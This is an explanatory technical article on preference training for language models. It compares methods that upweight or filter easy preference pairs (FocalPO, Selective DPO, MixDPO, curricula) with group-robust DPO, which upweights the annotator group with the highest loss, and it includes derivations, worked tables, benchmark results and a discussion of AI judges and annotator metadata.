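# Weighting preference training toward easy pairs or toward the worst-off annotator groups

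## Preference pairs, losses and annotator groups

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model toward answers that people prefer. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the marked ones. Annotators often disagree, and one model has to learn from all of them, so developers have to decide which judgments should count most in training.

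Two lines of work weight preference pairs in nearly opposite ways. Easy-pair methods give more weight to comparisons that the model already ranks correctly or on which annotators agree. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) gives more weight to the annotator group with the highest loss, meaning the group whose choices the model predicts worst. No study seems to have run both on the same data with known annotator demographics, so a comparison has to rest on derivation and indirect evidence. The question of which annotators to prioritize also comes up before training. AI simulators can label comparisons cheaply, but they imitate some people less accurately than others, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies whose real judgments to buy with a limited budget.

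### From a pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). The label records which response won, but not by how much.

To turn such labels into numbers, most methods use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which also serves to rate players from match results. Each response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

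$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits these rewards with a separate network, then trains the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$ is $\pi(y|x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

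Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward network is unnecessary. The best model for a given reward has a known form, $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hopeless to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin:

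$$m = \beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the annotator's actual choice.

Because of the reference model, $m$ measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses, not which response is now more probable. The model equals its reference at the first step, so every pair starts at $m = 0$. If the reference strongly favoured the rejected response, the model may still assign that response a higher probability after $m$ becomes positive. For DPO, "ranks correctly" means $m > 0$.

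The constant $\beta$ sets how much movement a given margin requires. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching $m = 2$ takes a shift of 20 in the bracketed log-ratio; with $\beta = 0.5$ it takes 4. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model near its reference. (Some papers define $\beta$ the other way up, among them Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, where a large value means more drift.)

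### The weight already inside DPO

Training moves the model along the gradient of the loss, and for DPO the gradient on one pair is

$$-\,\sigma(-m)\;\beta\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

Stepping against this gradient makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the step, so it acts as an implicit weight on the pair.

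| Margin $m$ | Loss | Built-in weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

A pair at $m = -2$ has about 7.4 times the weight of a pair at $m = 2$, so plain DPO emphasizes pairs the model gets wrong, even before any reweighting. This emphasis levels off as $m$ falls. From $m = -2$ to $m = -4$, the loss nearly doubles, but the weight rises only from 0.88 to 0.98. Most of the effect comes from positive $m$, where pairs the model has already learned contribute less and less to the updates as $m$ grows.

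Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the factor could make the language model degenerate. This is likely because each pair then pushes just as hard after the model has learned it as before, so nothing stops the rejected response's probability from falling without limit. However, giving a misranked pair more weight does not guarantee that the model learns it. In earlier experiments, DPO rarely corrected the pairs it had misranked, so *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shifts weight toward the pairs the model already ranks correctly.

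### Weighting pairs, annotators or groups

Uniform weighting, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all pairs. A reweighted loss multiplies each pair's loss by a chosen factor $w$, so the pair's total weight in the gradient becomes $w \cdot \sigma(-m)$ if $w$ is held fixed during the step. Designers can set $w$ for each pair individually, or so that every annotator or every group has equal influence. These choices give pairs different weights when some people label more than others. Suppose three annotators label 60, 30 and 10 pairs, with the first two in group A and the third alone in group B.

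| What counts equally | Annotator 1 (A, 60 pairs) | Annotator 2 (A, 30 pairs) | Annotator 3 (B, 10 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each pair | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Each annotator | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Each group | 33% | 17% | 50% |

Real datasets are lopsided in this way. One widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic holds 169,352 judgments from 115 people, an average of about 1,470 each. Under uniform weighting, a person who labelled twice as many pairs as someone else counts twice as much.

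The percentages describe only the chosen factor $w$. If the model has margin 2 on all 90 pairs from group A and margin −2 on all 10 from group B, with uniform weighting, the built-in weights $\sigma(-m)$ sum to 10.7 for group A and 8.8 for group B. Group B therefore has 45% of the total built-in weight with a tenth of the data. (Each group's actual effect on the update also depends on how large the bracketed gradients are and whether they point the same way.) Group DRO adds another factor. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies $\sigma(-m)$ by a group weight that grows with the group's accumulated losses, and corrects for group size to keep small groups from falling behind.

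Uniform weighting also favours some kinds of response over others, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that, in the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a reward free to take any value on each response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Borda counting is an old voting rule that favours compromise candidates.

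Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries (reward 4 for long, 1 for medium, 0 for short), another strongly prefers short ones (the same rewards reversed), and the third mildly prefers medium ones (reward 1 for medium, 0 for long or short). Long and short summaries each average a reward of 1.33 across readers, and medium ones average 1. Yet the medium summary beats either extreme in 50.3% of comparisons, because two of the three types mildly prefer it in each comparison. DPO therefore narrowly ranks it first, although no type strongly wants it, because the labels don't record how strongly readers prefer one summary to another.

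Many developers also take a majority vote among annotators before training begins. This discards the dissenting labels, so no choice of $w$ can recover them.

### Minority preferences and contested preferences

A minority preference is one that a smaller share of people hold, whether or not they form a demographic group. A contested preference is one where informed annotators disagree about which response in a pair is better. The two can occur separately, but people often conflate them when arguing about weighting.

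A preference can be rare among annotators without being contested. For example, a user might mention using a screen reader and ask for a comparison of phone plans. One response is a wide table drawn in text characters, and the other is a plain list. Few annotators need the list themselves, so only a minority prefer it. But the rest would be unlikely to dispute that the list serves this user better once someone explained how a screen reader handles the table.

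*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected real examples of contested pairs. In one, the prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. If four annotators split two against two over that pair, it is contested and neither side is a minority. Such pairs are common. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, about 39% of pairs showed disagreement beyond ties and slight preferences.

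A preference can also be both. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one. Where believers are the smaller share of annotators, their preference is a minority preference on a contested pair, and further explanation would not settle it. (The pair also has to exist. If the model never writes the religious reply, annotators never compare it with anything, and weighting has nothing to act on.)

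DPO's loss has no term that separates these cases. The screen-reader pair, the bereavement pair and a pair on which an annotator misclicked can all have $m = -2$. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish such annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. They object that current preference datasets routinely collapse several people's judgments into one label, which hides the difference.

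### What serving different people could mean

Pluralistic alignment means training or steering AI systems to serve people whose values and preferences differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

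- **Overton pluralism**: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, here expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and keeping current access. (The Overton window is a term from politics for the range of views that the public finds acceptable.) Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a badly drawn range produces false balance.
- **Steerable pluralism**: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that somebody specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. The danger here is stereotype, when a broad label stands in for people who differ among themselves.
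- **Distributional pluralism**: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, its answers should split the same way. It reproduces harmful views in proportion too, unless something else filters them out.

Preference training can work against the distributional form. Sorensen and colleagues compared survey answers with the answers of several models before and after alignment. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance to US respondents' answers rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. These models are old, and the comparison covers alignment training as a whole, so it cannot show whether any choice of weights caused the change.

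A match on the overall distribution can also mislead, because a model can achieve it while getting each group badly wrong. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50% exactly.

The effect of the weights depends on whether the prompt identifies the annotator group. Ramesh and colleagues include the group's identity in the prompt, so their model can in principle answer each group differently, and the weights mainly affect how well it learns each group's preferences. Without that information, the model has the same output probabilities for every group, so when two groups disagree, the weights determine whose preference prevails.

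Weighting by group also requires knowing who the annotators are. Annotator metadata is what a dataset records about the person behind each label: an identifier, perhaps age, gender, country or religion, and sometimes stated values. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 participants with full demographic breakdowns, and according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study using the data, each participant also wrote a short "constitution" describing how an AI should behave. An identifier is enough to weight annotators equally, but weighting groups requires demographic fields or some other way of sorting people. Several people must label the same pair to show whether it is contested, and PRISM is little help here because each of its prompts has a single annotator. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which covers the safety of chatbot conversations, combines rater demographics with many ratings per item.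 Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts.

Shirali and colleagues proved that without annotator metadata, no method can learn the average reward across types of user, however many anonymous comparisons it uses. Outsiders can rarely check what metadata commercial developers hold. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

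## Giving more weight to easy pairs

Easy-pair methods need only the pairs and a measure of difficulty, not annotator metadata, so developers can apply them to almost any preference dataset. But researchers measure difficulty in several ways, and a pair that is easy by one measure can be hard by another.

### Three meanings of "easy"

A pair can be called easy if a trained model has a low loss on it. Easiness in this sense depends on the model as well as the pair, and it shifts during training as the margins change.

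A pair can also be easy because one response scores much higher than the other. The scores usually come from another AI model. To train LLM-jp-4, a Japanese language model, its developers had the open model gpt-oss-120b rate several responses to each prompt from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), they paired the best response with the worst, and kept the pair only if the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. People can report the gap too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants marked responses as "much better" or only "slightly better", and the researchers tested models on the "much better" pairs alone because slight preferences were less stable. (Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time.)

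Finally, a pair can be easy because annotators agree on it. Most training sets have too few labels per pair to measure agreement. Selecting for it can also remove dissenting annotators, not just mistakes. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), on data annotation practices, argues that high agreement scores require eliminating annotators who disagree or their labels.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a pair that is easy for people and hard for a model. The prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. One response is correct, and the other is about a tenth of the right size. Anyone with a calculator would pick the correct one, yet the pair had a higher loss under Mistral-7B than roughly 60% of the dataset. Another pair with a similar loss asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino, which anyone who reads both languages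 could judge. A pair can also be hard for people and easy for a model. A model that has learned to favour long answers would have a low loss on the necklace pair whenever the 356-word response won, even if the annotators split two against two.

Researchers disagree about how closely loss and quality gap go together. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three bands by loss and found that the rating gaps from GPT-4 overlapped heavily across the bands. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used losses that Gao's team had released and report a clear positive correlation with the rating gap. (They presumably mean that wide gaps go with low losses. Taken literally, a positive correlation would mean that the pairs with the widest gaps are the hardest for the model.)

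### FocalPO: discounting badly misranked pairs

Liu and colleagues adapted FocalPO from focal loss, a method from object detection that shifts training toward hard examples, and reversed its direction. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, the loss on one pair is

$$-\,p^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is plain DPO. Liu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.05$. The factor $p^\gamma$ is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair correctly and shrinks toward 0 as the model's probability for the annotator's choice falls. It never exceeds 1, so easy pairs gain weight only relative to hard ones.

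The derivative with respect to $m$ has two terms, because $p^\gamma$ and $\log p$ both change with the margin. Together they replace DPO's built-in weight $\sigma(-m) = 1-p$ with

$$p^{\gamma}\,(1-p)\,(1+\gamma\log p)$$

| Margin $m$ | DPO weight | FocalPO weight ($\gamma = 0.05$) | FocalPO as a share of DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 40% |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 65% |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 80% |
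| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 99% |

The FocalPO weight is a bell-shaped function of $m$. With the $\gamma$ that Liu and colleagues use, it peaks at about $m = -2.2$, although they describe it as highest near zero margin. It would peak at zero only with $\gamma$ near 0.42. The method therefore mainly reduces the weight of badly misranked pairs. A pair at $m = -2$ still has 6.0 times the weight of a pair at $m = 2$, compared with 7.4 times under DPO, so correctly ranked pairs don't get priority over misranked ones.

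The change may be even smaller in practice. For Mistral-7B, Liu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.01$, so the log-ratio must shift by 200 for $m$ to reach −2. If most pairs stay between −0.5 and 0.5, FocalPO changes their relative weights by only about 5%.

They trained on UltraFeedback, which most of the work on easy pairs also uses. It has about 61,000 prompts with responses from several language models, and GPT-4 rated the responses. Each training example pairs a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one. The second model, Llama-3-Instruct 8B, was trained on pairs of its own responses, and a reward model called ArmoRM chose the winners.

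The results come from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and an AI judge (here GPT-4 Turbo) compares the trained model's answer to each one with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, and a length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 harder prompts and reference answers from an older GPT-4.

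With Llama-3-Instruct, FocalPO had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% on AlpacaEval, against 48.2% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, its win rate was 34.6%, against 33.1% for DPO. The AlpacaEval difference is large for 805 prompts, but the Arena-Hard difference is smaller than the standard error of roughly two points that 500 prompts imply. FocalPO's AlpacaEval lead over SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model, was also small (54.7% against 53.7%). With Mistral-7B, FocalPO's gains over DPO were smaller, from 20.6% to 22.5% on AlpacaEval (length-controlled) and from 16.4% to 17.1% on Arena-Hard.

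Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, multiplying the loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$ to favour misranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. They used $\gamma = 1$ for this test but 0.05 for FocalPO, so the two differ in strength as well as direction. The reverse loss gives a pair at $m = -2$ about 36 times the weight of one at $m = 2$. This is nearly five times DPO's ratio, whereas FocalPO lowers that ratio by less than a fifth. The test is evidence against a very strong emphasis on misranked pairs, but a mild one might do no harm.

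### Selective DPO: dropping the hard half

Gao and colleagues remove hard pairs instead of discounting them. Their basic measure of difficulty is the learned step, the earliest training step after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4. They computed it for 300 pairs outside the training data, in 40 runs with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned the pairs in much the same order each time, even when the training data differed, so difficulty is not just due to chance in a single run.

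Finding the learned step means checking the margin after every update, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore use validation loss, the DPO loss on a pair from a model that didn't train on it. It ranks pairs almost identically (the rank correlations are 0.92 to 0.93). Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train one DPO model on each half. Do this three times, which gives six reference models. (These are separate from the frozen $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss.)
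2. Score each pair with the three models that did not train on it, and average the losses.
3. Keep the 50% of pairs with the lowest average loss, and train the final model on them from easy to hard.

The easier half of the pairs has $w = 1$ and the harder half has $w = 0$. On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues report these gains as 9–16%, meaning percentage points. They acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses, and the length-controlled gains were smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points respectively. Excluding the harder pairs matters more than ordering the easier ones, since training on the easier half in random order did about as well as training on it from easy to hard.

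Their explanation is that some pairs are too hard for the model to learn. They argue that labelling errors are not the main cause, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. To test their explanation, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of a smaller dataset, adding the easiest remaining pairs first. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. These figures are rough because they are peaks of curves fitted to ArmoRM's scores, but they suggest that a larger model can use more of the hard pairs.

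Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, found something similar with hard prompts, meaning prompts where a model's own responses get low average rewards. They compared training on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts with training on the same number of easier ones. For a Llama-3.1 8B model that had only been through basic fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate was 24.2% with hard prompts and 29.5% with easier ones. For the more heavily trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 34.3% and 34.8%. If hard examples hurt mainly because the model is weak, the case for dropping them gets weaker as models improve, and all these models are small by current standards.

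### Keeping the hard pairs

Dropping a pair also discards its better response, which might be worth imitating. Pang and colleagues keep it. Their method, MixDPO, calls a pair difficult when the two ratings differ by less than 0.5, which covers 7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback. It applies DPO to the other pairs first, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the difficult ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given text, here the preferred response, and ignores the rejected one:

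$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

$T$ is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the response, and $y_{w,t}$ is the token at position $t$.

The switch is meant to avoid likelihood displacement, a known problem in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. DPO only rewards a wider margin, and the margin can grow while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the preferred response. (It still depends on the label, though. If the rater chose the wrong response, the model learns to imitate the wrong one.)

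Pang and colleagues compared the methods with GPT-4.1 as judge. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

Selective DPO's advantage in this test disappears after correcting for the judge's bias toward longer answers. But on Arena-Hard with the same model, MixDPO did worse than DPO, winning 16.6% of comparisons compared with DPO's 20.4%. MixDPO is also sensitive to the threshold for sending pairs to supervised fine-tuning. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.5, which sends about half the pairs to supervised fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%.

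Other researchers report that hard pairs are the most useful ones. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) computed margins with an already preference-trained model and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. Across four datasets, models trained on these pairs beat models trained on the full data in over 67.5% of cases. They reason that DPO's gradient is largest when the margin is near zero, but this is true only if no margin is negative. Because they rank pairs by signed margin, the pairs that the selecting model misranks come first. If it misranks more than 10% of the data, all the selected pairs are misranked ones.

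This looks like a direct contradiction of Gao and colleagues, but the setups differ in too many ways to say what causes the disagreement. One possible cause is that Gao and colleagues measured difficulty with copies of the model they were about to train, whereas Qi and colleagues used a separate model. The pairs Qi and colleagues labeled "hard" may therefore be well within the final model's ability. For models that handle both images and text, *DA-DPO* (2026) also gives easy pairs less weight, on the grounds that models overfit to them. Reducing the weight of easy pairs worked better than deleting them, which removed some useful variety.

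One way to reconcile these findings is to combine two measures of difficulty. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) proposes selecting pairs where a reward model estimates a large quality gap that the model in training has not yet learned. These pairs count as easy when difficulty is measured by quality gap, but as hard when it is measured by loss. GPT-4 agreed with their labels more often than with the labels of pairs selected for a large quality gap alone.

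### Reversing labels and removing conflicts

Some methods can reverse a label that conflicts with the model's own ranking of the two responses, not just ignore it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The weight stays at 1 if the model's ranking matches the label or only mildly conflicts with it, and falls as the conflict grows. At 0.5 the pair has no effect on training, and at 0 the model trains on the opposite label. In the paper's tests, the method's win rate did not drop as the share of deliberately flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. But those labels were known errors, and an annotator who sincerely preferred the response that the model ranks lower would produce the same kind of conflict.

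*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses two reward models together to decide whether to keep or flip each label. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones, so automatic correction can match most people's judgment quite well. With a single reward model, agreement on flipped labels was only 57% or 61%.

Another group of methods removes pairs on which different criteria conflict. For example, one response may be more honest but less helpful than the other. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of samples from UltraFeedback, which rates such aspects separately. They trained a small reward model for each aspect. For each pair labelled on one aspect, they added up the reward gaps predicted by the models for the other aspects, and they kept the 30% of samples where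 the other aspects most strongly supported the label.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate to 26.1%, from 20.0% with DPO on all pairs, labelled by overall rating. Training on a random 30% of the samples gave 19.6%, so the gain came from which samples were chosen and not just from using fewer. Training on the samples with the most conflict made the model worse than it was before preference training.

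The paper defines conflict as mainly a data-quality problem, not a real trade-off between aspects. If honesty and kindness sometimes do conflict, this filter removes the pairs that could teach the model how to balance them. The conflicts are also between one AI rater's scores on different criteria, so they don't show whether people would disagree about the same pairs.

### Easy-first curricula

A curriculum keeps hard pairs but uses them later in training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a common scheme in which a judge ranks four responses to each prompt. The best and worst form the easy pair, the best and third-best the medium pair, and the top two the hard pair. Training uses all the easy pairs first, then the medium, then the hard. The ranking only compares responses to the same prompt, so an "easy" pair from one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair from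 another.

In image generation, *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) similarly starts with pairs that have wide gaps, but it leaves out ambiguous pairs to avoid fitting the quirks of the reward model. *CLewR* (2026) uses a curriculum for translation that restarts during training, and it counts a pair as easy when the two translations are dissimilar. That measure may not carry over to other tasks, because Pang and colleagues found that dissimilar responses in UltraFeedback tended to have smaller rating gaps.

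The results are mixed. When Gemma2-9B was trained to translate into Catalan, adding CLewR to DPO lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 26.1 to 22.7, but adding it to a related method called CPO raised the score from 36.7 to 40.3. Xiao and colleagues found no benefit from ordering prompts from easy to hard, although removing the hardest ones did help. Along with Gao and colleagues' result for shuffled easy pairs, this suggests that the gains come mostly from leaving out hard examples.

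*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses a curriculum that orders separate reward models for different users instead of ordering pairs. It aims to serve every user rather than a single average target. The order can branch, so that training for one user prepares the model for training on several others. The method needs a reward model for each user, which the usual preference dataset cannot supply.

### AI judges on both sides

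In most of these experiments, AI models supplied the training labels and also scored the results.

| Study | Source of training labels | Judge of results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4; ArmoRM | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Gao and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo; ArmoRM for the model-size test |
| Pang and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues | A Skywork reward model | AlpacaEval 2's AI judge |

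This creates a risk of circularity. In UltraFeedback, a large quality gap means that GPT-4 scored one response much higher than the other, and a later GPT-4 model then judges whether training on such pairs worked. Some of the gain could come from a closer fit to the preferences of GPT-4 models. The labels are also open to dispute. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined several open DPO datasets and found that an independent reward model disagreed with a non-negligible share of the labels in most task categories.

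The choice of judge can change win rates a lot. Gao and colleagues list a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% for DPO with Llama-3-8B, which they took from the SimPO paper. Pang and colleagues evaluated what appears to be the same released model with GPT-4.1 and got 9.4%. Selective DPO was 6.7 points ahead of DPO in the first comparison and half a point behind in the second. Pang and colleagues also retrained Selective DPO, so the judge may not explain the whole reversal.

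AI judges often agree with people, which is a reasonable defence of using them. *TaP* (2025) compared labels on 300 prompts and found that agreement between humans and AI annotators was close to 80% or higher, about as high as agreement among the humans. But the AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, so a dataset with AI labels may show less disagreement than it would if a group of people had labelled the same pairs. An average agreement rate also doesn't show whose preferences differ from the AI labels.

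None of the experiments on DPO weighting and filtering measured results by annotator group. Where the labels came from a single AI rater, there were no groups to compare. Qi and colleagues included one dataset of human preferences, SHP, but it derives them from Reddit votes and has no demographic information. The gains are evidence about average quality as rated by AI judges, and they don't show whether the model got better or worse for any group of people.

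An average can hide a large loss in one area, such as mathematics. Selective DPO more than doubled Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but the model scored only 14.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, against 30.4% after ordinary DPO. FocalPO caused a smaller drop with Llama-3-Instruct (72.6% against 75.4%). Gao and colleagues say Selective DPO's score fell because many mathematical pairs were in the half they had removed, and because the model often gave the right answer in the wrong format. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%. They could find and fix this problem because a mathematics benchmark existed, but they had no comparable test for the preferences of a particular group.

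## Giving more weight to the worst-off group

Unlike easy-pair methods, group DRO needs to know each annotator's group, so that a developer can calculate a separate loss for each one. Ramesh and colleagues brought the idea to DPO from image classification and language-model pretraining, and the result is group-robust DPO. (Their abbreviation for it is GRPO. In most other work, including the survey *RLHF* by Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), GRPO means Group Relative Policy Optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to one prompt and has nothing to do with groups of people.)

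### The objective as a game

Let $L_g(\pi)$ be the average DPO loss of model $\pi$ on the pairs from group $g$. Group-robust DPO looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

Under uniform weighting, a group with 2% of the pairs gets 2% of the weight in the average loss, so the model can do badly on that group without raising the average much. The worst-group objective is the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, regardless of its size.

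The maximum is awkward to train on directly, because the worst group can change from one update to the next. An equivalent form uses a set of group weights $\alpha_g$, which are never negative and add up to 1:

$$\min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

The two forms agree because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. If three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the highest possible weighted average is 0.9, which requires putting all the weight on the third group.

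This is a two-player zero-sum game. One player chooses the model to minimize the weighted loss, and the other chooses the weights to maximize it. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. All groups with nonzero weight then have the same loss, and any group with a lower loss has zero weight. Ramesh and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if developers train only the model's last layer, because the loss is then a convex function of the parameters (any local minimum is also a global minimum).

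### One training step

The algorithm updates both players in turn. Let $N$ be the number of pairs in the dataset and $N_g$ the number from group $g$. All groups can start with equal weights. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a pair at random from the whole dataset. Call its group $g$ and its loss under the current model $\ell$.
2. Multiply the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
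3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model on this pair, with the gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g\,N/N_g$.

(Ramesh and colleagues print the loss without its minus sign when they describe this algorithm. Taken literally, that would shrink the weight of a group with a high loss.)

The DPO loss is always positive, so every draw raises the weight of the group it came from and lowers the others. After many draws, the weights are proportional to the exponential of $\eta$ times each group's accumulated loss, so a steady difference in loss between two groups makes the ratio of their weights grow exponentially. Because past losses count, a group that catches up with the others keeps its extra weight until its loss falls below theirs.

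### Correcting for group size

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being drawn less often. A group with 10% of the pairs appears in 10% of the draws, and the factor multiplies the effect of each of those draws by 10. The logarithm of a group's weight (before step 3) therefore grows by $\eta L_g$ per draw on average, regardless of the group's size.

Weighting by inverse group size uses the same factor but keeps every $\alpha_g$ equal throughout training. It corrects for how much data each group has, but not for how badly the model fits that data. The earlier example with 90 pairs from group A at margin 2 and 10 pairs from group B at margin −2 shows the difference. The table gives each group's share of the total gradient weight, including DPO's built-in weight $\sigma(-m)$.

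| Weighting | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 55% | 45% |
| Inverse group size | 12% | 88% |
| Group-robust DPO after 100 draws, $\eta = 0.01$ | 2% | 98% |

The last row holds the margins fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In real training, group B's loss would fall as the model learned its pairs, so its weight would grow more slowly.

Ramesh and colleagues compared these options on 300 simulated pairs from two groups. When the groups differed only in size (80% and 20% of the pairs), weighting by inverse group size did nearly as well as group DRO, and in one variant exactly as well. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weighting was identical to plain DPO, and only group DRO lowered the highest group loss.

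One group was made harder by having it compare the most similar options, while the other group compared the most different ones. The harder group's pairs therefore tended to have small quality gaps, and a filter that kept only pairs with large gaps would have removed much of that group's data. This is the clearest conflict between the two families of methods.

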